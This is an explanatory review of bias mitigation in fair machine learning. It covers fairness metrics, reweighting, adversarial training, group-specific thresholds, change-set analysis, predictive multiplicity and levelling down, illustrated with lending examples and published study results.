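# Transparency and opacity in fair machine learning: why the effects of bias mitigation are often poorly reported

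## What does a bias mitigation method do, and in what ways can it be opaque?

Bias mitigation methods change a machine learning system so that its decisions, or its errors, fall more equally on different groups of people, such as men and women. The field that studies them, fair machine learning, grew quickly after lenders, employers and courts began using statistical models in decisions about individuals. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, gathered 341 publications on such methods and found that the yearly number more than doubled between 2017 and 2018. Researchers usually judge a method by comparing accuracy and fairness scores from before and after the change. Critics within the field argue that these scores leave out most of what an affected person would want to know.

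Most of the methods apply to binary classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes. A bank might build one from records of what past borrowers earned, what they owed, and whether they repaid. A training algorithm turns those records into a formula that gives each new applicant a score, and the bank lends to everyone whose score passes a threshold. Two rates describe how well the classifier works. The true positive rate is the bank's acceptance rate among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate is its acceptance rate among those who would default.

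Nearly all the evidence comes from tabular data, with one row per person and one column per attribute, and may not apply to systems that work on text or images.

### Measuring fairness between groups

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and the model accepts 60 of the men and 30 of the women. Demographic parity requires each group to receive the favourable decision at the same rate, and this model misses it by 30 percentage points. The p%-rule expresses the same gap as the lower acceptance rate divided by the higher, which here is 30% over 60%, or 50%. Equal rates would give 100%. US regulation commonly treats 80% as the lowest acceptable figure (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024, *Bias Mitigation Methods*).

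Neither figure depends on who would have repaid, but equalized odds does. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defined it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as requiring every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Suppose 60 of the men and 40 of the women in the pool would repay, and the model accepts 54 of those men and 24 of those women, plus six men and six women who would default. The true positive rate is then 90% for men and 60% for women. The false positive rate is 15% for men (six of 40) and 10% for women (six of 60), so the model meets neither requirement.

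A flawless model, one that accepted exactly the 60 men and 40 women who would repay, would satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity, with a ratio of 67%. Hardt and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer their own measure. They add that demographic parity permits a lender to choose qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. Their argument is weaker where the recorded outcomes are suspect. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give the example of an employment bureau whose past clients systematically favoured white men for senior posts. A model that accurately predicts those records will repeat the preference.

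All of these measures are group averages, so different decisions can produce the same value. The ratio in the lending example reaches 100% if the bank accepts 60 women, if it accepts only 30 men, or if it accepts 45 of each.

### Three places to intervene

Bias mitigation methods fall into three families by the stage at which they act. Hort and colleagues counted 123 publications on methods that alter the training data (pre-processing), 212 on methods that alter the training itself (in-processing) and 56 on methods that act on a trained model or its outputs (post-processing). Some publications cover more than one family.

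Reweighting, which its inventors spell "reweighing", is a pre-processing method. Kamiran and Calders illustrate it with ten past job applicants. Four of the five men were hired, and two of the five women. If hiring were unrelated to sex, hired women would make up 30% of the data, because half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired. They make up 20%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 30/20, or 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.67 for a rejected woman, 0.75 for a hired man and 2 for the one rejected man. In the weighted data both sexes have a hiring rate of 60%, and the training algorithm gives an error about the rejected man more than twice the weight of an error about a hired man. The method needs everyone's sex in the training data, but Kamiran and Calders designed it so that the finished model need not use a new applicant's sex.

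Balancing the data does not guarantee that a model's decisions will be balanced between groups. In simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), reweighting roughly halved the gap in positive prediction rates between two groups, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points in one setting.

Adversarial training is an in-processing method. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train two models together: a predictor, which estimates whether an applicant will repay, and an adversary, which estimates the applicant's sex from the predictor's output alone. Each training step adjusts the predictor to lower its own error and raise the adversary's, and a correction term removes any part of the adjustment that would help the adversary. Once the adversary can do no better than guess from the overall proportions of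 men and women, the output carries no information about sex, and demographic parity holds. A developer who wants equalized odds also gives the adversary the true outcome. The paper's proofs assume, among other things, that training reaches a stable result, which Zhang and colleagues concede is hard to guarantee.

In one of their toy examples, ordinary training put a weight of about +0.7 on group membership, while adversarial training put a weight of about −0.6 on it. The mitigated model therefore marked down members of the favoured group to offset the advantage they gained through another, correlated input. The adversary needs the protected attribute (the legally restricted characteristic, here sex) throughout training. The predictor usually takes it as an input too but does not have to, so whether the bank must ask new applicants for their sex depends on how the developer built the system.

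Hardt and colleagues proposed group-specific thresholds, a post-processing method, along with their fairness measure. The method does not change the trained model or its scores. The bank sets one threshold for men and another for women, chosen so that the true positive rates match. Matching the false positive rates as well may require randomisation. The system then accepts some applicants within a band of scores and refuses others at random, so two women with identical scores can get different decisions. The bank needs the scores, outcomes and sex of past applicants to set the thresholds, and the sex of every new applicant to apply them. It does not need access to the model's internals, so the method suits a bank that bought its model from someone else.

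These requirements are a practical obstacle. Waller and colleagues point out that organisations often do not collect protected attributes, because of the expense or because they believe, sometimes wrongly, that the law forbids it. Using the attributes to alter a decision also carries a legal risk, and in the UK it is unlawful outside narrow exceptions. In their example, a recruiter with six interview places first picks four of ten men and two of ten women, then picks three of each after mitigation. The women's selection rate rises from 50% to 100% of the men's, but one place goes to a woman instead of a man because of her sex.

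### The usual test data

Researchers test most of these methods on a few public datasets. Four are used very often, and *FairRF* (2026), which presents a new mitigation method, still uses all four. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) is the source for the origins of the first two below.

- Adult: people from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, 48,842 in the full version; the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
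- COMPAS: defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk-scoring system of that name assessed in 2013 and 2014; the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years.
- German Credit: 1,000 bank customers, each with a label of good or bad credit risk.
- Bank: clients in a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign; the task is to predict who will open a term deposit, and the protected attribute is usually age.

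Adult fits the lending example only loosely, because its "favourable decision" is a prediction that someone has a high income, and nobody in the survey gained or lost anything from it. Fabris and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, advise scepticism about sweeping real-world claims based on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and they call attempts to extract a sex variable from German Credit "noisy at best".

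### Four kinds of opacity

Complaints that fair machine learning is opaque run together at least four problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar kind of opacity comes from a model too complex for a person to follow. One of the six classifiers that Ionescu and colleagues tested was a random forest of 200 decision trees. Each tree is a branching set of rules, and the model combines the results of all 200, so no loan officer could trace a refusal through them.

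A different problem arises when nobody shows what mitigation did to individuals, and this can happen even with a very simple model. Ionescu and colleagues applied reweighting to logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the inputs, in 3,000 simulated datasets. Where the group with the higher rate of true cases was a minority, reweighting raised the share of its cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. The fairness score improved because the gap between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from those extra misses. Overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points. Because the data were artificial and the labels correct by construction, the size of the effect may not carry over to a real clinic. Anyone could have read every coefficient of the model, so this problem is separate from complexity. Publishing each group's miss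 rate would have revealed the shift, but not which people it affected.

Undocumented choices about data and design are a third problem. The COMPAS dataset has 7,214 records in *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023), 6,172 in *Towards Fair Machine Learning Software* (2023) and 5,875 in *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (2021), which kept only black and white defendants. If a paper names the dataset but not the filter, readers cannot tell which people it covers.

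Commercial secrecy is another source of opacity. In the parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), the researchers had no access to the model behind the COMPAS scores and used a random-number generator to make up the explanations they showed participants.

A bank could solve the first problem by printing the full formula of a mitigated logistic regression in its annual report. Its customers would still not learn how many of them the bank now refuses but would have accepted under the old formula.

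### The criticism and who makes it

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, argue most directly that "the bias mitigation process itself is not transparent", in addition to the resulting model often being opaque. They compare methods that reach similar scores by changing the decisions for different people. Waller and colleagues argue that every mitigation method adds another layer of automated processing that someone must explain, and that the people who develop these methods rarely acknowledge this. Goethals, Calders and Martens (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, object that comparisons between groups overlook what happens within each group.

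Two related arguments are easy to confuse with the complaint about bias mitigation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions should rest on models simple enough for people to understand, whether or not anyone has adjusted them for fairness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concerns models whose outputs pass every standard fairness test but whose reasoning is still unfair. Either argument could be right even if the complaint about mitigation is wrong, and vice versa.

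The testable version of the criticism is that an accuracy score and a fairness score, before and after mitigation, do not show which people received a different decision, in which direction it changed, or whether a second run of the same method would affect the same people.

Hardt and colleagues partly defend the usual practice. They deliberately chose a measure that depends only on predictions, outcomes and group membership, because often nothing else about a score is public, and because looking further means making subjective or causal assumptions about particular inputs. They also proved that measures of this kind cannot distinguish some situations that people would judge differently. Their defence has some force against demands that developers open up their models, but it does not answer the request for a record of changed decisions. Anyone who has both models' decisions on the same applicants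 can compare them without knowing how either model works.

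## What can differ between two models with the same fairness score?

Suppose the bank that accepts 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women uses a model that is right about 160 of the 200 applicants. It can choose among three mitigation methods: Method A rejects 30 of the accepted men, Method B rejects the other 30, and Method C accepts 30 more women and leaves the decisions about men unchanged. Suppose also that the original model decided 12 cases wrongly and 18 rightly in each of these batches of 30. Reversing a batch then corrects 12 mistakes and creates 18 new ones, so each method leaves 154 correct decisions.

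| | Men accepted | Women accepted | p%-rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 30 | 50% | 80% |
| Method A | 30 | 30 | 100% | 77% |
| Method B | 30 (the men A rejects) | 30 | 100% | 77% |
| Method C | 60 | 60 | 100% | 77% |

The three methods have the same results on both scores, but every man who keeps his loan under A loses it under B, and C makes 120 loans while A and B make 60 each. Publishing true positive rates would distinguish C from A and B, because A and B each halve the number of creditworthy men who get a loan, from 36 to 18, and C does not. It would not distinguish A from B, because both accept the same number of people who would repay and the same number who would default in each group.

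### Comparing decisions person by person

Krco and colleagues base their analysis on the change set, the group of people who receive different decisions from the original model and the mitigated model. To compare methods, they divide the number of people in every method's change set by the number in at least one, a ratio called intersection over union. This ratio is zero for A and B. If B had rejected 15 of the same men as A and 15 others, it would be 15 out of 45, or 33%.

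When several models with about the same overall scores decide individual cases differently, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. The usual definition, which *Same Model, Different People* (2026) also gives, concerns models of nearly equal accuracy. Krco and colleagues tested whether adding a fairness requirement narrows the choice of models and makes them more alike, and they turned their tests into FRAME, a framework of five questions. For the bank, the answers would be as follows.

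- How many people did the mitigation affect? Thirty of 200, whichever method the bank picks.
- In which direction did their decisions change? All for the worse under A and B, all for the better under C.
- What happened to the acceptance rate? It falls from 45% to 30% under A and B and rises to 60% under C.
- Who are the affected people? The counts cannot answer this. The bank would have to look at the age, income and other attributes of the people in the change set.
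- Does the mitigated model remain unfair to part of the population? Men and women might have equal rates overall but not among applicants under 25, for example.

The last two questions require data on the applicants' attributes as well as both models' decisions.

Some developers already report how many decisions their methods reverse. *BiasGuard* (2025), which presents a post-processing method of the same name, gives this number for each method it compares. BiasGuard reversed the fewest decisions in four of five experiments and still had the best fairness score. Reversing few decisions is an advantage if experts have already checked the original model, but the number doesn't show whose decisions changed.

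### What FRAME found

Krco and colleagues ran five methods ten times each on five tabular datasets. Three of the datasets are Adult, COMPAS and Bank. The fourth is a Dutch census file in which the task is to predict who has a prestigious occupation, and the fifth, which they call Credit, covers credit card clients who may default (it is not German Credit). The original model was a neural network. Two of the methods were adversarial training and group-specific thresholds. The other three need a word of explanation:

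- Learning Fair Representations (LFR) re-encodes the training data to remove information about the protected attribute and keep as much as possible of the rest.
- Reject option classification (ROC) reverses decisions about which the original model was unsure.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR) trains a series of models that put different costs on different errors, then combines them.

The researchers tuned the methods, where they could, to reach similar accuracy and fairness. The overlap between the change sets was below 9% on every dataset, and below 2% on Credit with demographic parity as the goal.

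On Adult, LFR and ROC had nearly the same accuracy (81.7% and 82.3%), similar p%-rules (93% and 90%) and changed about the same share of decisions (11.7% and 11.2%), but their acceptance rates were very different. The original model gave the favourable prediction, a high income, to 27.9% of men and 8.8% of women. LFR brought both groups to between 17% and 18%. ROC cut the men to 9.3% and left the women at 8.8%, which is levelling down, or making groups more equal by leaving some people worse off and nobody better off. A lender choosing between the two on the published scores would not know that one would approve about 17% of its applicants and the other about 9%.

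Some changes worked against the goal of closing a gap that favoured men. On Adult, 37% of EGR's changes and 15% of LFR's promoted a man or demoted a woman. Krco and colleagues suspect that many of these changes are by-products of keeping the model accurate.

The researchers also compared the people whose predictions each method changed. Among women, those affected by LFR differed from those affected by adversarial training mainly in marital status, relationship status and education. Among men, those affected by LFR differed from those affected by ROC in country of origin and investment gains. But when the researchers ran the methods again, different attributes separated the groups, so an auditor could not report that "LFR affects unmarried women" and expect it to hold for the next model. The methods were more consistent in failing to help the youngest people. For those under about 26, the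 p%-rule stayed below 50% with nearly every method that aimed at demographic parity, and ROC did only slightly better.

Retraining also changed which people a method affected. Each cell in the table gives the average share of people whose decision changed, then the share whose decision changed in all ten runs. All the methods here aimed at demographic parity.

| Dataset | LFR | Adversarial training | EGR | ROC | Group-specific thresholds |
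|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.66% / 2.40% | 11.55% / 4.15% | 18.89% / 0.06% | 11.17% / 11.17% | 8.57% / 8.49% |
| COMPAS | 24.51% / 3.25% | 16.54% / 1.51% | 31.12% / 29.70% | 13.64% / 13.64% | 15.98% / 13.52% |
| Credit | 6.74% / 4.21% | 7.43% / 3.10% | 18.41% / 0.03% | 0.42% / 0.42% | 1.03% / 0.64% |

In an average run on COMPAS, adversarial training changed the prediction for about one defendant in six, but only one in 66 had their prediction changed in every run. Reject option classification (ROC) changed predictions for the same people in every run because it applies a fixed rule to a fixed set of scores. Retraining the original model could change those scores and therefore which people are affected.

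### How much of the disagreement is real?

The overlap figures are less dramatic than they look. Overlap is the number of people in every change set divided by the number in at least one. The first number cannot exceed the size of the smallest change set, and the second cannot be less than the size of the largest, so the overlap cannot exceed the smallest size divided by the largest. On Credit, that limit is 0.42 divided by 18.41, or 2.3%, so an overlap below 2% was close to inevitable. The low overlap shows that the methods changed very different numbers of people, but it is hardly any evidence of whether they chose the same ones.

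Even the 0.42% figure is doubtful, because Krco and colleagues also report that ROC lowered the acceptance rate on Credit by more than three percentage points for both men and women, which would require changing more than 3% of decisions. If that is right, group-specific thresholds changed the fewest decisions and the ceiling was closer to 5.6%, which is still low.

On Adult and COMPAS, the ceiling on overlap is about 45%, so an overlap under 9% is informative. But it may overstate how much the methods differ, because a person drops out of the intersection if even one method does not change their outcome. If five methods each changed a random 60% of the same pool of people, the overlap among all five would be about 8%, even though any two would overlap by 43%. Figures for each pair of methods would be more useful than one figure for all five.

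The EGR models hardly count as equivalent alternatives to the others, because they were the least accurate on every dataset. On COMPAS, their accuracy was 62%, against 73% for adversarial training. EGR may also randomise its predictions by design. According to the documentation of Fairlearn, one of the two software libraries that Krco and colleagues drew on, calling EGR's prediction function twice on the same data may give different answers. AIF360, the other library, also describes the result as a randomised classifier. According to Fairlearn's *Mitigation* page, many definitions of fairness cannot be satisfied without randomisation.

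If a fitted EGR model decides some cases at random, part of its instability comes from that randomness rather than from retraining. A person whose decision had a 50% chance of changing in each run would have about a 0.1% chance of a change in all ten, and the share of people whose decisions changed in every run is that low or lower for Adult and Credit. The exception is COMPAS with demographic parity as the goal, where EGR was almost perfectly stable, perhaps because one model in the mixture carried nearly all the weight. When the goal was equalized odds, the share changed in every run on COMPAS fell from 29.7% to 0.07%. Whether the randomness enters during training or at the moment of decision makes no difference to the applicant, but it matters to an auditor because Fairlearn gives access to the probabilities and a developer could publish them.

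The main finding holds even without EGR and the joint overlap. On Adult, the accuracies of LFR, adversarial training and ROC were within two percentage points of one another, and each method changed between 11% and 12% of decisions, but their acceptance rates were roughly 17%, 14% and 9%, respectively. With LFR and adversarial training, many of the people whose decisions changed also differed from run to run.

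The same method can also affect acceptance rates very differently from one experiment to another. *Reranking individuals* describes another experiment with LFR and ROC on Adult, using default settings. There, ROC raised the overall acceptance rate from 24.7% to 39.3%, whereas in the FRAME experiment it cut the rate to about 9%. LFR accepted 0.5% of people, compared with about 17% in the FRAME experiment. This version of LFR had an almost perfect fairness score and 76.6% accuracy, but a model that refused everyone would have been about 76% accurate, because only 24% of the people in the data had a high income.

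### Does mitigation make decisions more arbitrary?

Most training procedures involve random numbers, so retraining a model changes some decisions even without mitigation. FRAME compares the mitigated models with a single original model, so it cannot separate this random variation from the effect of mitigation. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) measured this variation in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*. They trained ten original models that differed only in the random seed (the number that starts the random steps), applied mitigation methods to each, and measured how much each person's score varied across the ten models before and after mitigation.

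One dataset holds results from Brazil's college entrance exam, with race as the protected attribute. The gap between groups, averaged over true and false positive rates, was 0.28 in the original models. Mitigation cut it to 0.04, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Judged by fairness and accuracy alone, this is an excellent result. But with two of the methods, ROC and one called Reduction, scores varied less between models for half of the people and much more for the other half. In a similar test on American high-school students, the original models mostly agreed. After mitigation, predictions stayed consistent for roughly half of the students, but for 20% they were about as predictable as a coin flip.

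One objection is that ROC outputs a yes or no, which varies more between runs than a score does. Long and colleagues anticipated this and converted the original models' scores to decisions as well. Among the people whose results were not steady throughout, the largest group had received the same decision from every original model but differing decisions after mitigation. A second objection is harder to dismiss. Reduction comes from the same 2018 paper as EGR, so the two studies are less independent than they look, and deliberate randomisation may again explain some of the variation.

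The effect is not universal. The Leveraging method produced models that agreed on 90% of the people in the Brazilian data, and Long and colleagues consider this no cause for concern. Tightening the fairness requirement did not noticeably increase the variation between models.

Adding a fairness requirement can leave more room for models to disagree. Long and colleagues give a small example in which each model applies one threshold to one input. Without the requirement, one threshold makes the fewest errors, and everyone would choose it. But its gap between the groups is 0.15, and the requirement allows at most 0.10. Among the thresholds that meet the requirement, two tie for the fewest errors. Anyone whose input lies between them gets a yes under one and a no under the other, and neither accuracy nor fairness gives the developer a reason to prefer either.

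They also prove that equally accurate and fair models can give every person conflicting decisions. For example, 20 models could each classify two groups of 100 people, with the first model wrong about five people in each group, the second wrong about a different five, and so on until each person has been misclassified once. Each model is 95% accurate in both groups, so all 20 are equally accurate and, by that measure, perfectly fair, but no one gets the same decision from all of them. The earlier preprint, *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023), stated the theorem for any data distribution. The published version claims only that such a dataset exists, and adds conditions on group sizes under which the construction works more widely.

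The theorem shows that good accuracy and fairness scores cannot rule out arbitrary decisions. It gives no reason to expect this much disagreement from real training. Its measure of disagreement is also strict, because it counts a person if any two models disagree about them. In the example with 20 models, any two models make the same decision for 90% of the people.

Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of many mitigated models. On the Brazilian data, averages of 30 models varied no more than the original models had. On the American data, averaging 17 models was enough to achieve this. The averaged models kept their low fairness gaps in the experiments, but there is no proof that they always will. The method requires training and maintaining 30 models instead of one.

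### Changes in the order of applicants

Mitigation can also change the order of people whose decisions stay the same. If a bank lends to the 60 highest-scoring applicants this year but has money for 80 next year, the order of the people just below the original cutoff matters too. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals and colleagues use a statistic called Kendall's tau to compare people's positions before and after mitigation. Across all possible pairs of people, it is the share whose order stays the same minus the share whose order reverses, so it runs from 1 (identical order) to −1 (complete reversal).

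Among women in the Adult dataset, adversarial training gave a tau of 0.78, so about 11% of pairs swapped places. LFR gave 0.002, so the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one. The Meta Fair Classifier, which takes the chosen fairness measure as an input, nearly reversed the ranking on data about law students, with a tau of −0.76. Group-specific thresholds don't change any scores, so their tau is 1. A post-processing method for equalized odds that randomly reverses decisions within each group also has a nominal tau of 1. It can reject a person with a very high score and accept someone from the same group with a very low one, but tau doesn't reflect these reversals.

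These results come from a neural network with one hidden layer, run with default settings. The near-random order from LFR probably shows the risk of using the method carelessly more than a fixed property of the method. It would also help to know the tau between two runs of the original model, for the same reason that Long and colleagues needed ten such runs.

*Reranking individuals* argues that whether a new order within a group is a defect depends on how the data are biased. Suppose an employer has paid women 10% less than men at every level of education. A model trained on those records scores all women too low but still ranks them correctly among themselves. A lower threshold for women corrects this, and reordering them can only do harm. If the records also treat some women worse than others, such as mothers, then the order within the group is itself biased and ought to change. The paper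 proves that the order should change if and only if the bias varies within the group, assuming that the original scores are the best anyone could obtain from the biased data. It criticizes many methods for reordering people when nobody has claimed that the order within the groups was wrong. It accepts, however, that there can be a practical reason to use such methods, since a bank may lack the data or the legal right to use separate thresholds.

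### When is an arbitrary choice unfair?

Krco and colleagues argue that choosing one mitigated model from several that appear equal also chooses, without justification, which people it will disadvantage. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this literature, likens such design choices to a coin flip by the developer. The review adds that when a bank tells a refused applicant how to qualify next time, a change of model can make that advice worthless after the applicant has followed it. People outside the field seem to share these concerns. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Meyer and colleagues in which stakeholders considered this kind of arbitrariness unfair.

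The natural reply is that any choice among equal models is arbitrary, including the original one. If a bank can lend to only 30 of 60 equally promising men, it must refuse the other 30, and no procedure will give it a reason to refuse one man rather than another. A lottery might even be the fairest way to choose.

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) summarises an argument by Creel and Hellman, who accept much of this. They think arbitrariness becomes a serious concern only when the same system is so widely used that it repeatedly shuts out the same people. For a borderline applicant with an even chance of refusal by any one model, the chance that ten banks all refuse is less than one in a thousand if the banks use unrelated models, but one in two if they all license the same one. On this view, arbitrariness in a single bank's mitigated model is a minor concern, but arbitrariness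 in the default settings of a popular software library could be a serious one.

The reply works only if the alternatives are equal, and matching fairness scores do not establish that. A bank would not consider methods A and C tied, since one makes twice as many loans as the other. A and B have the same totals for men and women, but A might reject the men under 30 and B the men over 30. Age is also a protected attribute, so the bank would have a strong reason to care which method it chose, but it could discover the difference only by looking at the change sets. Much of the apparent arbitrariness therefore comes from not knowing about differences that someone could have weighed. Some methods may still be tied after an honest comparison, and a lottery between those is defensible.

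It also matters whose decisions depend on chance. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) ask whether arbitrariness does any harm if it affects only very uncertain cases or affects every group equally. They derive the probability that a person's decision will flip among all models of nearly equal accuracy, and find that it depends on how certain that person's outcome is and on features of the dataset. Similarly, in an exploratory test by Krco and colleagues, most methods mainly changed decisions about people for whom the original model was unsure. Such changes are easier to defend, unless one group, such as women, makes up most of the uncertain cases.

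Dai and colleagues conclude that a company should search for the fairest of the equally accurate models, because one picked at random is, on average, much less fair. Their mathematics covers every possible assignment of decisions to people, including many that no training procedure would produce, so a real search would have fewer models to choose from.

When a person makes the final decision, two models can give an applicant different scores and the reviewer may still decide the same way. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, points out that research has largely neglected whether disagreement between models affects the final decision.

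Disagreement between models can also be mild. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. Using data on about 17,500 releases, they built simple scoring models with whole-number weights, then looked for others with similar accuracy and small differences in error rates between groups. They found many with quite different weights, yet the models' predictions for individual prisoners agreed substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. This is a useful check on the theorem of Long and colleagues, but it comes from one simple type of model, in which every weight had to point in a direction prison staff would expect. Neural networks are far less constrained, so their predictions could differ more.

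For the disagreements that remained, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk level that any of the models assigns. This always resolves conflicts in the prisoner's favour and needs no lottery, but it does not transfer easily to lending. If the bank lent to everyone either method A or method B accepts, it would lend to all 60 men and the same 30 women, and the p%-rule would be back at 50%.

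## Which groups gain and which lose?

A gap between two groups can narrow because the worse-off group gains, the better-off group loses, or both lose but the better-off group loses more. In the earlier lending example, the model approves 90% of the 60 men who would repay and 60% of the 40 women who would, a gap of 30 percentage points. It rejects the other 22 people who would repay. Three mitigated models could each cut the gap to 10 points.

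- One approves 90% of the men and 80% of the women, and turns away 14 people who would have repaid.
- One approves 70% of the men and 60% of the women, and turns away 34.
- One approves 55% of the men and 45% of the women, and turns away 49.

A difference score is one rate minus the other, so it is the same for all three models. Ratios have a similar weakness. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares two models. The first has true positive rates of 50% for its worst-served group and 60% for its best-served group, while the second has rates of 65% and 95%. The second model is better for both groups, but differential fairness, a common measure based on the ratio between the best and worst rates, ranks the first as fairer.

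### The levelling-down argument

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this problem is the default in the field. Most researchers define fairness as a smaller gap between groups, achieved with the least possible loss of overall accuracy, and a developer can meet that definition by making people worse off. Their main example is cancer screening. If a system misses more cancers in one group than in another, a developer can equalise the miss rates by missing more cancers in the better-served group, which helps no patient.

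They allow that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but they find that researchers in the field don't do the measuring and reporting needed to justify it. They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. The software toolkit *OxonFair* offers this option. *OxonFair* (2024) shows a model that must detect at least 70% of true cases in each group in a set of skin images, though someone still has to decide whether 70% is enough.

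### Findings on images and text

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of mitigation methods on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face photographs. The models had to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses, and the protected attribute was sex. On average over 13 attributes, every existing method in the study lowered accuracy for both sexes, including the one for which the original model was already less accurate.

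Zietlow and colleagues start from the fact that a large neural network can learn its training images almost perfectly. A model that makes no errors on the training data has an error rate of zero for both men and women, so a fairness penalty calculated on those data has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images. The penalty can still damage the model, for instance by adding noise to its training, and the gap shrinks as accuracy declines for everyone. In the extreme case, a model that guesses at random satisfies equalized odds perfectly. The researchers are tentative about which mechanism is at work in which method, and their analysis does not cover demographic parity, which a perfect classifier can violate.

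They also propose generating extra training images for the worse-served group. With 10,000 original images, this raised that group's accuracy very slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, and overall accuracy rose too. But the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so anyone judging by the gap alone would have rejected the change.

Maheshwari and colleagues studied image and text data, grouping people by several attributes at once. On CelebA, the original model's false positive rate was 8% for the best-served group and 36% for the worst-served. A method called FairGrad raised these rates to 14% and 39%. Its differential fairness score was still slightly better than the original model's, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Adversarial training lowered both rates, to 7% and 32%.

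Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that most methods level down, but they say this of any method that leaves either the best-served or the worst-served group worse off. Many people would accept one of these methods, which raised the best-served group's false positive rate from 8% to 9% and cut the worst-served group's from 36% to 34%.

### Eight methods on tabular data

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same thing happens with tabular data. They used the Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank datasets, plus Mep, where the task is to predict healthcare needs. Considering sex, race or age separately gives eight prediction problems, and considering two attributes together gives three more. They trained four types of model on each problem, from logistic regression to a neural network, making 44 tasks.

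Three of their eight methods are adversarial training, reweighting and post-processing for equalized odds. The others are more recent:

- FairSMOTE rebalances the training data and removes labels it identifies as biased.
- LTDD removes the biased parts of input features.
- MAAT combines a model trained for accuracy with one trained for fairness.
- FairMask replaces each person's protected attribute with a guess based on their other attributes.
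- MirrorFair trains one model on the original data and one on a counterfactual version, then combines their predictions.

The researchers ran each method 20 times on each task. The table covers the 32 tasks with a single protected attribute. It shows in how many tasks a group's selection rate (its rate of favourable decisions) changed significantly, then the share of tasks in which the change was also large by the researchers' statistical criterion. The "privileged" group is the one that models usually favour.

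| Method | Unprivileged: rose / fell | Large rise | Privileged: rose / fell | Large fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 16 / 4 | 50.0% | 4 / 14 | 43.8% |
| Reweighting | 21 / 0 | 62.5% | 0 / 22 | 59.4% |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 22 / 0 | 62.5% | 1 / 17 | 37.5% |
| FairSMOTE | 24 / 0 | 75.0% | 8 / 20 | 62.5% |
| LTDD | 17 / 2 | 53.1% | 2 / 15 | 40.6% |
| MAAT | 21 / 0 | 62.5% | 2 / 19 | 56.3% |
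| FairMask | 15 / 0 | 37.5% | 0 / 11 | 31.3% |
| MirrorFair | 28 / 2 | 84.4% | 2 / 15 | 46.9% |

"Large" here describes how consistent a change was, not its size. The criterion, Cliff's delta, compares every mitigated run with every original run, and a change counts as large if the mitigated rate is higher (or lower) in about 71% of the pairs. A tiny change can count as large if the results hardly vary between runs. FairMask lowered the privileged group's selection rate by only 1.5 percentage points on average, but the fall was large in 31.3% of tasks. Reweighting lowered the privileged group's rate by 4.3 points and raised the unprivileged group's by 3.6.

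Tasks with two protected attributes have four groups, such as white men and non-white women. Across these tasks, the least privileged group's selection rate rose in 68% of the combinations of method and task, and the most privileged group's fell in 49%. The second most privileged group's rate rose in 23 combinations and fell in 25.

### Zero-sum or levelling down?

Chen and colleagues reserve "levelling down" for cases where the unprivileged group gains nothing. They found that this group usually did gain, so they call the pattern zero-sum, meaning that one group gains while the other loses. Mittelstadt and colleagues found much the same pattern in their tabular tests but called it levelling down, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

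The changes are not quite zero-sum either. Adversarial training lowered the privileged group's selection rate by 2.6 points on average and raised the unprivileged group's by 0.6, while MirrorFair raised the rate for the whole population by 2.3 points. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which one group's selection rate fell as the fairness limit tightened and the other's rose by less.

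The counts by Chen and colleagues also treat the two groups separately. Across all methods and tasks, the privileged group's rate fell in 52% of cases and the unprivileged group's rose in 64%. Both changes could have happened together in anywhere from 16% to 52% of cases. The researchers found that larger fairness improvements go with larger losses for one group and larger gains for the other, but this is close to guaranteed because they calculate the fairness scores from the same rates.

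The pattern also doesn't hold for every method on tabular data. Reject option classification, which Chen and colleagues did not test, levelled down on the Adult dataset in the FRAME experiment.

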